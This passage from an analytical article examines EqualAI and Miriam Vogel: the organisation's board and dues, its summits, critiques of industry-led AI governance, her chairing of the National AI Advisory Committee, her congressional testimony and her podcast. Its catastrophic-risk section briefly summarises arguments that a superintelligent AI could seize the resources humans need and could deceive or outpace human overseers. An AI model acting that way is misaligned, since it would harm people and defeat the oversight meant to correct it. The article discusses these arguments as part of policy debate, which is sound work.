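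LoCascio and Greenberg left the board on 24 October 2024. The other five members stayed and, with Yoel Roth and JoAnn Stonier, made up a board of seven. The departures left LivePerson, a founder of EqualAI, with none of the seven seats, down from two. LivePerson's share of EqualAI's income between the founding and these departures is unknown.

EqualAI counts six of its seven directors as independent, meaning roughly that EqualAI doesn't pay them and they don't do substantial business with it. An executive of a dues-paying company can still qualify. Townsend, the treasurer, works for SAS, which was listed as a member, and EqualAI used his praise of the badge programme to advertise it. Baxter, the secretary, taught in the programme.

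Members elect EqualAI's directors, but the board decides at its sole discretion which members can vote. Trade associations often give paying members a say in who runs them, and there is no sign that EqualAI's board has abused its control over voting rights. But people outside the membership have no formal way to replace the directors.

### The summits

EqualAI's *Responsible AI Summit* describes the annual meeting as the culmination of the badge programme, where badge participants meet other people working on AI governance. EqualAI wants each summit to lead to a publication. The 2023 meeting contributed to the white paper with the six pillars, and the 2024 meeting discussed how a company can measure whether its governance works.

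RAND, a US research institute, cosponsored the 2024 summit in Washington. Digital IT News' *EqualAI Summit Aligns AI leaders on Metrics for AI Governance*, which reads like a press release, names four speakers: Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican; Elizabeth Kelly, who directed the US AI Safety Institute; and Keith Sonderling, a commissioner of the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. Four companies on EqualAI's list of members sent representatives (AWS, Verizon, PepsiCo and M&T Bank), as did Northrop Grumman and Google DeepMind, which had helped write its white paper.

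Participants discussed how to evaluate AI models and the products built on them, which systems need attention first, and which metrics and tools to use for monitoring. Vogel said that their "alignment on metrics" was a great step forward. RAND published the proceedings in February 2025. Yeung and colleagues, including Vogel and EqualAI's director of strategic initiatives, Tina Huang, sound less confident there and emphasise two obstacles.

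One is technical. Companies are unsure how rigorous external evaluations of AI models are, and they use the models for different purposes with different levels of risk. A bank that buys a customer service chatbot may have to rely on tests someone else ran on the underlying model. The bank can't tell from a high score on those tests whether the chatbot will explain its overdraft fees correctly. If the bank also wants to use the model to help assess loan applications, it will need other tests and a stricter standard.

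The companies had good reason to be unsure. In November 2024, Paskov, Berglund and Smith noted that no standards existed to ensure the quality of evaluations of general-purpose AI. They proposed requiring that an evaluation measure what it is supposed to measure (internal validity), produce results that hold outside the test (external validity), produce the same results when other people repeat it (reproducibility), and be usable by other organisations (portability). The bank's problem is mostly external validity.

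Evaluation practice was still patchy in 2026, at least for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of such models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the paper's proposed criteria, and most met none. Developers had not been aiming at these criteria, which were new, but a company choosing one of these models would still have had little information on which to base its choice.

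The other obstacle is inside the company, where conflicting goals can discourage people from investing in governance. Suppose a product manager's bonus depends on launching by June. If she spent another month on testing, she would lose the bonus, while the company would get a benefit nobody would notice, perhaps a lawsuit that never happens. Yeung and colleagues also stress company culture, which matters because a manager is more likely to delay a launch if she has seen a colleague do so without being penalized.

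EqualAI is better placed to help with this second obstacle. The white paper had already suggested linking pay to work on reducing AI risk, and EqualAI could ask members to try it and publish the results. Better model evaluations need technical work that a group with five employees can't do by itself.

EqualAI held another summit in 2025, which it advertised as "uniting industry leaders to shape effective AI governance and drive innovation forward". It does not seem to have published proceedings like those of 2024, though it may regard its playbook for boards as the result. Its 2026 home page still featured the 2025 summit and did not announce a new one.

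### The debate over industry-led governance

Hardly anyone has criticised EqualAI itself in print. Axios came closest when it suggested that EqualAI's white paper might add to the clutter, but that did not concern the organisation's funding or independence. Few outsiders appear to have examined EqualAI at all, so the lack of criticism is only weak evidence in its favour. The more serious objections are to industry-led governance in general, but several of them apply to EqualAI.

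The most obvious problem is that EqualAI depends on dues from the companies whose executives it trains and which it presents as leaders in responsible AI. If seven members paid equal dues, expelling one for careless use of AI would cost EqualAI a seventh of that income. Its conflict-of-interest policy requires directors to disclose a financial interest in a transaction and abstain from the vote. This is sensible for individual deals but doesn't address the organisation's general dependence on the companies it would have to criticise.

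A company can sign the membership statement, send an executive on the course and change nothing else. EqualAI has not reported how many members have tested their systems, or whether it has asked them.

People affected by AI also have little say. On the Council on Foreign Relations panel, Vogel listed a "lack of stakeholder input" among the problems that the speed of AI creates. Yet the speakers and organisations named in the account of the 2024 summit are politicians, officials and large companies, with no group representing workers, job applicants or consumers. EqualAI has done somewhat better elsewhere, with Givens, a civil liberties advocate, teaching in the badge programme and Gonzales on the board. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, told the Council audience that consumers have a voice because they can report a chatbot's bad answers, but they don't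 use it. A rejected job applicant has even less of a voice, since she may not know that software ranked her.

Critics have also questioned the tools that companies use to govern AI. In *Risky Analysis*, a World Privacy Forum report, Kaye and Dixon (2023) reviewed guidance, questionnaires, frameworks and software from around the world. They concluded that these tools too often lack meaningful oversight and can create "a false sense of confidence" unless somebody checks that they work. They recommended documentation, outside review and safeguards against conflicts of interest.

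Their survey did not assess EqualAI. It concentrated on tools from governments and international bodies, including the NIST framework, so the problem isn't confined to industry. An untested government questionnaire can mislead a company as badly as one its peers wrote, although the government doesn't risk losing membership dues.

The main reply to these objections is that companies are using AI now and the law is slow. When the white paper came out, Vogel told Axios, "If you wait a year or two, it's too late." Companies facing the same problem can tell each other what worked, including details that a statute wouldn't contain. Meghna Sinha, a vice president at Verizon, said in EqualAI's publicity that the badge sessions had shaped how to prioritise the problems her team had to solve. EqualAI chose that testimonial, but the benefit it describes is believable.

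Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) give the reply more support in their RAND report, *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*. They argue that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks of transformative AI in time, because private firms do most of the advanced work and technology moves faster than regulation. They recommend that smaller companies using AI start with a named executive, an inventory of AI uses, a way to sort them by risk, and procedures that let humans override the system in important cases. EqualAI gives much the same advice.

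The report draws on a literature review, interviews and five tabletop exercises, in which participants play through a scenario. This evidence can show that the steps are feasible, but not that they reduce harm. Cibralic and colleagues also go further than EqualAI on incentives, suggesting that large purchasers, investors, insurers and industry groups include safety criteria in their purchasing and checks, so that a careless developer could lose business. EqualAI's members include large buyers of technology. If they jointly refused to buy hiring software that vendors wouldn't let them test, they would probably achieve more than they would with another statement of principles, though they would need advice on competition law first.

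The reply makes a convincing case for sharing advice, but a much less convincing one for trusting companies that have taken the advice, since speed does not prevent anyone from checking. EqualAI could ask each member once a year whether it has an AI inventory, how many high-risk systems it has tested, and how many it changed or withdrew as a result. It could publish only the totals, which would protect individual companies and still give outsiders some idea of whether the commitment affects what members do.

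Even good totals would be hard to interpret because the companies that join EqualAI are, by Vogel's account, not representative. At the Council on Foreign Relations, a consultant asked whether Vogel, like her, saw companies hesitating to invest in putting governance into practice. Vogel replied that the companies EqualAI works with "have self-selected" because they already want to do this. She contrasted them with companies in surveys, where 80% to 90% reported using AI and only 11% had controls or a framework in place.

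If EqualAI's members had better controls than other companies, they might have had them before joining or built them without joining. A fairer test would record which controls each company has when it applies, then compare companies that take the course immediately with similar applicants that wait a year. Because EqualAI has only a handful of members, it would need to run the comparison over several cohorts, and it would still learn little about companies that have no interest in governance.

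## Vogel's work with government and the public

Vogel has also worked with the government, which might regulate EqualAI's members. She chaired the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which advises the President, and testified to Congress. EqualAI held workshops for congressional staff. Vogel also hosts a podcast about AI for a wider audience.

### The National AI Advisory Committee

Congress created the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee in a law enacted on 1 January 2021. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Commerce appoints members with a broad range of expertise and perspectives, including people from universities, companies, nonprofits and federal laboratories. They advise on US competitiveness, research, jobs, legal accountability and other matters. The chair must also set up a subcommittee on AI in law enforcement.

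The U.S. Department of Commerce appointed the first 27 members of the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) in spring 2022, with Vogel as chair and James Manyika of Google as vice chair. Twelve members worked for companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia, and seven for universities. Most of the others came from nonprofits, and one from the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the trade union federation. The law that created the committee had set a deadline of January 2022 for its first report, but the committee didn't meet until May 2022. NAIAC's *Year 1 Report* came out in May 2023, 16 months late.

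Much of the committee's advice came from working groups and public sessions with outside experts. The full committee then had to debate and approve each recommendation. The version of NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter* filed in September 2024 requires a quorum of about half the members who have no conflict of interest in the matter. A NIST employee approves every agenda and attends every meeting. The committee acts "solely as an advisory body", so the President can ignore its advice without giving a reason.

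Vogel was still chair in May 2024, but a 2025 biography from the D.C. Bar calls her a former chair. Members generally serve three years, so she had probably left by spring 2025.

The first report contained 14 objectives and 24 proposed actions. Among other things, the committee called for federal agencies to adopt the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, for more senior AI posts in government, and for easier immigration for AI specialists. Over the following year it recommended a national AI literacy campaign, a system for reporting harm from AI, and stronger protection for civil rights. NAIAC's *Impact* (2024) reports 18 recommendation papers and 26 public sessions by May 2024.

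On 28 January 2025, eight days after President Trump took office, the committee approved a draft report for his administration. According to Akin's *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025), the report covered ten areas of policy and put competitiveness and innovation first among its themes. The public record of the committee's work seems to end there. NIST's *NAIAC* (2025) lists the committee's earlier publications and links to archived copies. The committee may still exist, because its charter runs until September 2028 unless the government ends it sooner.

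### Did the government follow its advice?

The committee believed that President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had put many of its recommendations into practice. NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024) sets passages of the order beside similar advice from the committee. The two are often close, but many people were advising the White House on AI that year, and some proposed the same things.

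One passage of the order launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared supply of computing power and data for researchers who can't afford their own. The committee had urged the government to build it, but the order describes the pilot as "consistent with past recommendations of the NAIRR Task Force", a separate group that Congress had ordered to plan the resource. The task force deserves most of the credit, because the committee was endorsing its plan.

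The committee more plausibly influenced the requirement for chief AI officers. It says it proposed such posts in its first report, and five months later the order required each agency to appoint one. However, HSToday described the proposal at the time as a single Chief Responsible AI Officer, perhaps in the White House budget office. The report may have asked for both. The passage of the order that NAIAC quotes doesn't mention the committee, although officials could have used the idea without crediting it.

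The Department of Commerce announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023. In December the committee recommended such an institute within NIST, and it later noted that the White House had implemented this recommendation. The December paper can't have been the reason for creating the institute, though the committee may have affected how it developed.

The committee was less successful with its November 2023 proposal for a pilot system for developers, companies and users to report harm from AI. Two years later, Vogel told the Council on Foreign Relations that there was still no standard definition of an AI incident, and that companies had to work out for themselves whom in government to contact.

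The committee's proposal for a literacy campaign resembles a Senate bill that would direct the Secretary of Commerce to run one for consumers. Supporters reintroduced the bill in May 2025, combined with another on AI education, according to Wagstaff's (2026) slides on Congress and AI. No document connects the bill to the committee's paper. The committee reported that a different Senate bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, cited its work as a foundation. That would be better evidence of influence than a resemblance, but Congress never passed that bill.

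Even where the committee influenced Biden's order, some of the effect was short-lived. Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, though that April his budget office told agencies to keep their chief AI officers.

Vogel's own contribution is even harder to determine. As chair, she could shape the committee's priorities, but she had one vote among more than twenty and published little about her disagreements with the result.

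### Chairing a public committee while running EqualAI

Vogel led the committee while running EqualAI, which depended on corporate dues. Two other committee members, Reggie Townsend of SAS and Susan Gonzales of AIandYou, also sat on EqualAI's board, so by about 2023 three of its seven directors were advising the President on AI. Amazon Web Services and SAS, two of EqualAI's corporate members, each had an executive on the committee.

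These links matter because the committee's advice could affect the companies' business. In October 2023, it urged every federal agency to make buying AI a priority, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell AI to the government. It also recommended that agencies adopt the NIST framework, on which EqualAI bases much of its teaching. EqualAI doesn't own the framework, which anyone can use for free, but when the government promotes it, EqualAI's course becomes more attractive.

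Several rules limited the risk. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires such committees to meet in public and have a fairly balanced membership. Members received no pay. Under the charter, members speaking for themselves are not to mention their membership unless they add that the views are their own.

According to NIST, committee members whom the government appoints for their personal expertise must file a financial disclosure form each year, follow conflict-of-interest law and take ethics training. The form is confidential. The charter doesn't apply these requirements to members who represent a particular interest. It is unclear which kind of member Vogel was, but in neither case could the public have read about her finances on such a form.

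The committee appeared reasonably balanced, although industry had the largest group. In a March 2023 letter to Vogel, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP, 2023) noted that it had earlier called for public participation in national AI strategy. That June the committee heard from the American Civil Liberties Union, the NAACP, disability advocates and several unions. Members could also publish separate opinions. Data & Society's *Member Perspective* reproduces a joint statement by some members, who welcomed many of the first report's recommendations but added views of their own.

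Nothing suggests that Vogel used the post improperly, and some of the committee's advice was inconvenient for companies. A system for reporting harm, for instance, would have created a record of their products' failures. EqualAI benefited mostly in reputation. In a 2022 announcement, it called the chairmanship "its new leadership role", as if the post belonged to the organisation. A company deciding whether to pay dues could easily have taken this as official approval of EqualAI. The government could have avoided that impression by choosing a chair from a university, who would have had less to gain from the title.

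### Testimony and workshops for Congress

Vogel testified on 13 October 2021 at an online hearing of the House Financial Services Committee's task force on AI. This appears to be the only congressional hearing where she has testified for EqualAI. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, held the "field hearing" on EqualAI's older list of events.

In her written statement, *Testimony of Miriam Vogel* (2021), Vogel warned that mortgage algorithms were repeating the country's history of housing discrimination by using proxies for race and class. She asked Congress to make clear that employment discrimination law covers decisions made with AI, and to specify what sellers of training data must disclose, much like nutrition labels on food. She also suggested that companies could tell regulators in their routine filings how they govern AI and who is responsible for it.

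Vogel took her strongest position on audits. She supported "mandates for auditable AI" in important uses and expected regular external audits with results the public could easily find. EqualAI asks much less of its own members, who promise to follow best practices in testing without committing to publish the results.

The House Committee on Financial Services' hearing record, *Beyond I, Robot* (2022), includes an exchange on what such audits should examine. Representative Anthony Gonzalez, the task force's senior Republican, asked whether it was better to judge AI by its outputs than to open it up and study each part. Vogel said that outputs always need testing, but that for sensitive uses it also helps to understand some of what happens inside. She also endorsed the White House's proposed AI bill of rights, as did the task force's chairman, Bill Foster, who said he hadn't yet seen a draft.

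EqualAI later reached congressional staff more directly through a pilot series on Capitol Hill, described in its *Responsible AI Policy Workshop*. The series was for staff from both parties and both chambers who already understood the basics of AI, and its topics included how to evaluate large language models and how to reduce bias. The speakers included officials from the White House and NIST, people from SAS, Amazon Web Services, M&T Bank and PepsiCo, and Cathy O'Neil, who also taught in the badge programme.

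All four of those companies were EqualAI members. The workshops followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they hear but not who said it. This encourages frank answers, and staff who write AI laws need to hear from companies that use AI. But it also prevents outsiders from finding out whether a company argued against a bill in a session. The advisory committee, by contrast, had to hold its debates in public.

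In March 2023 EqualAI also sat on a panel with IBM, SAP and two trade groups at a retreat of the New Democrat Coalition's Action Fund, according to Axios' *Who's schooling Congress on AI* (2023). In January 2024 it organised a briefing for congressional staff with Elham Tabassi, NIST's chief AI officer. Washington AI Network (2024), which co-hosted a reception afterwards, listed Senator Mitt Romney's chief of staff among the guests. These events show that EqualAI could get a hearing from people who write laws, but not that it changed any law.

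In February 2024, EqualAI also joined the AI Safety Institute's consortium as one of more than 200 initial members. NIST listed it alongside OpenAI, Anthropic, universities, banks and civil rights groups. The consortium had so many members that it is hard to tell from membership alone how much EqualAI contributed.

### Vogel's policy views

By late 2025 Vogel was asking government for less than she had in 2021. When asked at the Council on Foreign Relations where federal regulation might need to fill gaps, she named common definitions and education. She didn't repeat her call for mandatory audits or name a bill she wanted Congress to pass. Another questioner asked about investors and about a draft executive order that would create a task force to challenge state AI laws. Vogel answered only the question about investors.

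Vogel has practical reasons for wanting a common definition of an AI incident. At present, she said, each company has to write its own definition and procedure. If chatbots at three banks each gave 500 customers the wrong interest rate, one bank might record 500 incidents, another one incident, and the third none because nobody lost money. Regulators could not compare the three banks, and other banks would learn little from their mistakes.

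Vogel argued that the country leaves AI training to employers without deciding which skills they should teach or which courses work. She cited a survey in which about 72% of employees wanted their employer to train them, and pointed to differences by sex, age and region in how people use or view AI. She therefore wanted a nationwide effort on AI education, as her committee had recommended in 2023.

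For most other questions, Vogel expects courts to apply existing law, including contract, negligence and product liability law. One advantage is that people harmed by AI don't have to wait for Congress. But courts usually act after the harm, and their rulings take years, which makes it harder to give companies the clarity Vogel wants them to have about future liability.

### Catastrophic risk

An audience member asked the panel about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In his summary of Soares's argument, a superintelligent AI would not need humans and would take for its own use the electricity and farmland they depend on. Vogel replied that this fear "shouldn't be minimized, but it also shouldn't take precedence." She placed it among the nine kinds of risk in *Governing the Machine*, any of which could be the main risk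 in a particular use of AI, and said that good governance, including human oversight, would address them all.

Her committee, NAIAC, had taken a similar position in October 2023, saying that arguments about existential risk should not distract from AI's existing risks or crowd out its benefits.

People who put catastrophic risk first would object that extinction is not comparable to the other eight, because nobody would be left to learn from it, whereas a company can compensate a customer for a privacy breach and do better next time. Even a 1% chance of killing everyone amounts to about 80 million expected deaths. They would add that Vogel's remedy is aimed at the wrong organisations, because the danger comes from the few laboratories that build the most capable systems. A supermarket chain can keep an excellent inventory of its AI without making those systems any safer. A human overseer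 doesn't help much either if the system can deceive her or act faster than she can.

Vogel's view works well as advice to the supermarket chain, whose hiring tool is far more likely to discriminate than to cause human extinction. It is much weaker as national policy. A government can work on privacy and extinction at the same time, but it sometimes has to choose, most obviously over whether to slow the development of more powerful AI. Vogel told the same audience that the goal was not to slow innovation and that "Nobody wants that." Some people evidently did. Later in the discussion another panellist, Laura DeNardis of Georgetown University, mentioned a letter calling for such a slowdown, with some 30,000 signatures, though she thought its concerns distracted from more pressing problems.

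Vogel also overstated what the law does about this risk. She said that a company violates the European Union's AI Act if it doesn't keep humans in the loop of an automated system, but the Act requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk.

### The podcast and AI literacy

A Brookings biography from about 2022 lists Vogel as co-hosting the podcast In AI We Trust? with the World Economic Forum. Her co-host was the Forum's Kay Firth-Butterfield. According to an early description, each episode would try to answer a "big question" with leaders from government, technology and civil society.

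The later description does not mention the Forum. It describes Vogel talking to guests about AI governance, AI literacy, and people's hopes and fears. Some guests have had ties to EqualAI. One episode featured Robert LoCascio, whose company launched EqualAI, and another featured three graduates of the badge programme, from Verizon, Amazon Web Services and LivePerson. These guests can explain well how a company applies EqualAI's advice, but they are unlikely to be its toughest critics. Audience figures do not seem to be public.

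The podcast is now part of EqualAI's work on AI literacy. ASU+GSV Summit says that Vogel hosts it to raise literacy and awareness. That aim can conflict with EqualAI's goal of wider adoption, because someone who learns how often a chatbot invents facts may sensibly decide to use it less. EqualAI could test whether the podcast teaches anything by asking listeners to check a few AI answers, some of them wrong, before and after a series of episodes. The useful result would be how many errors they caught, whether or not they went on to use AI more.
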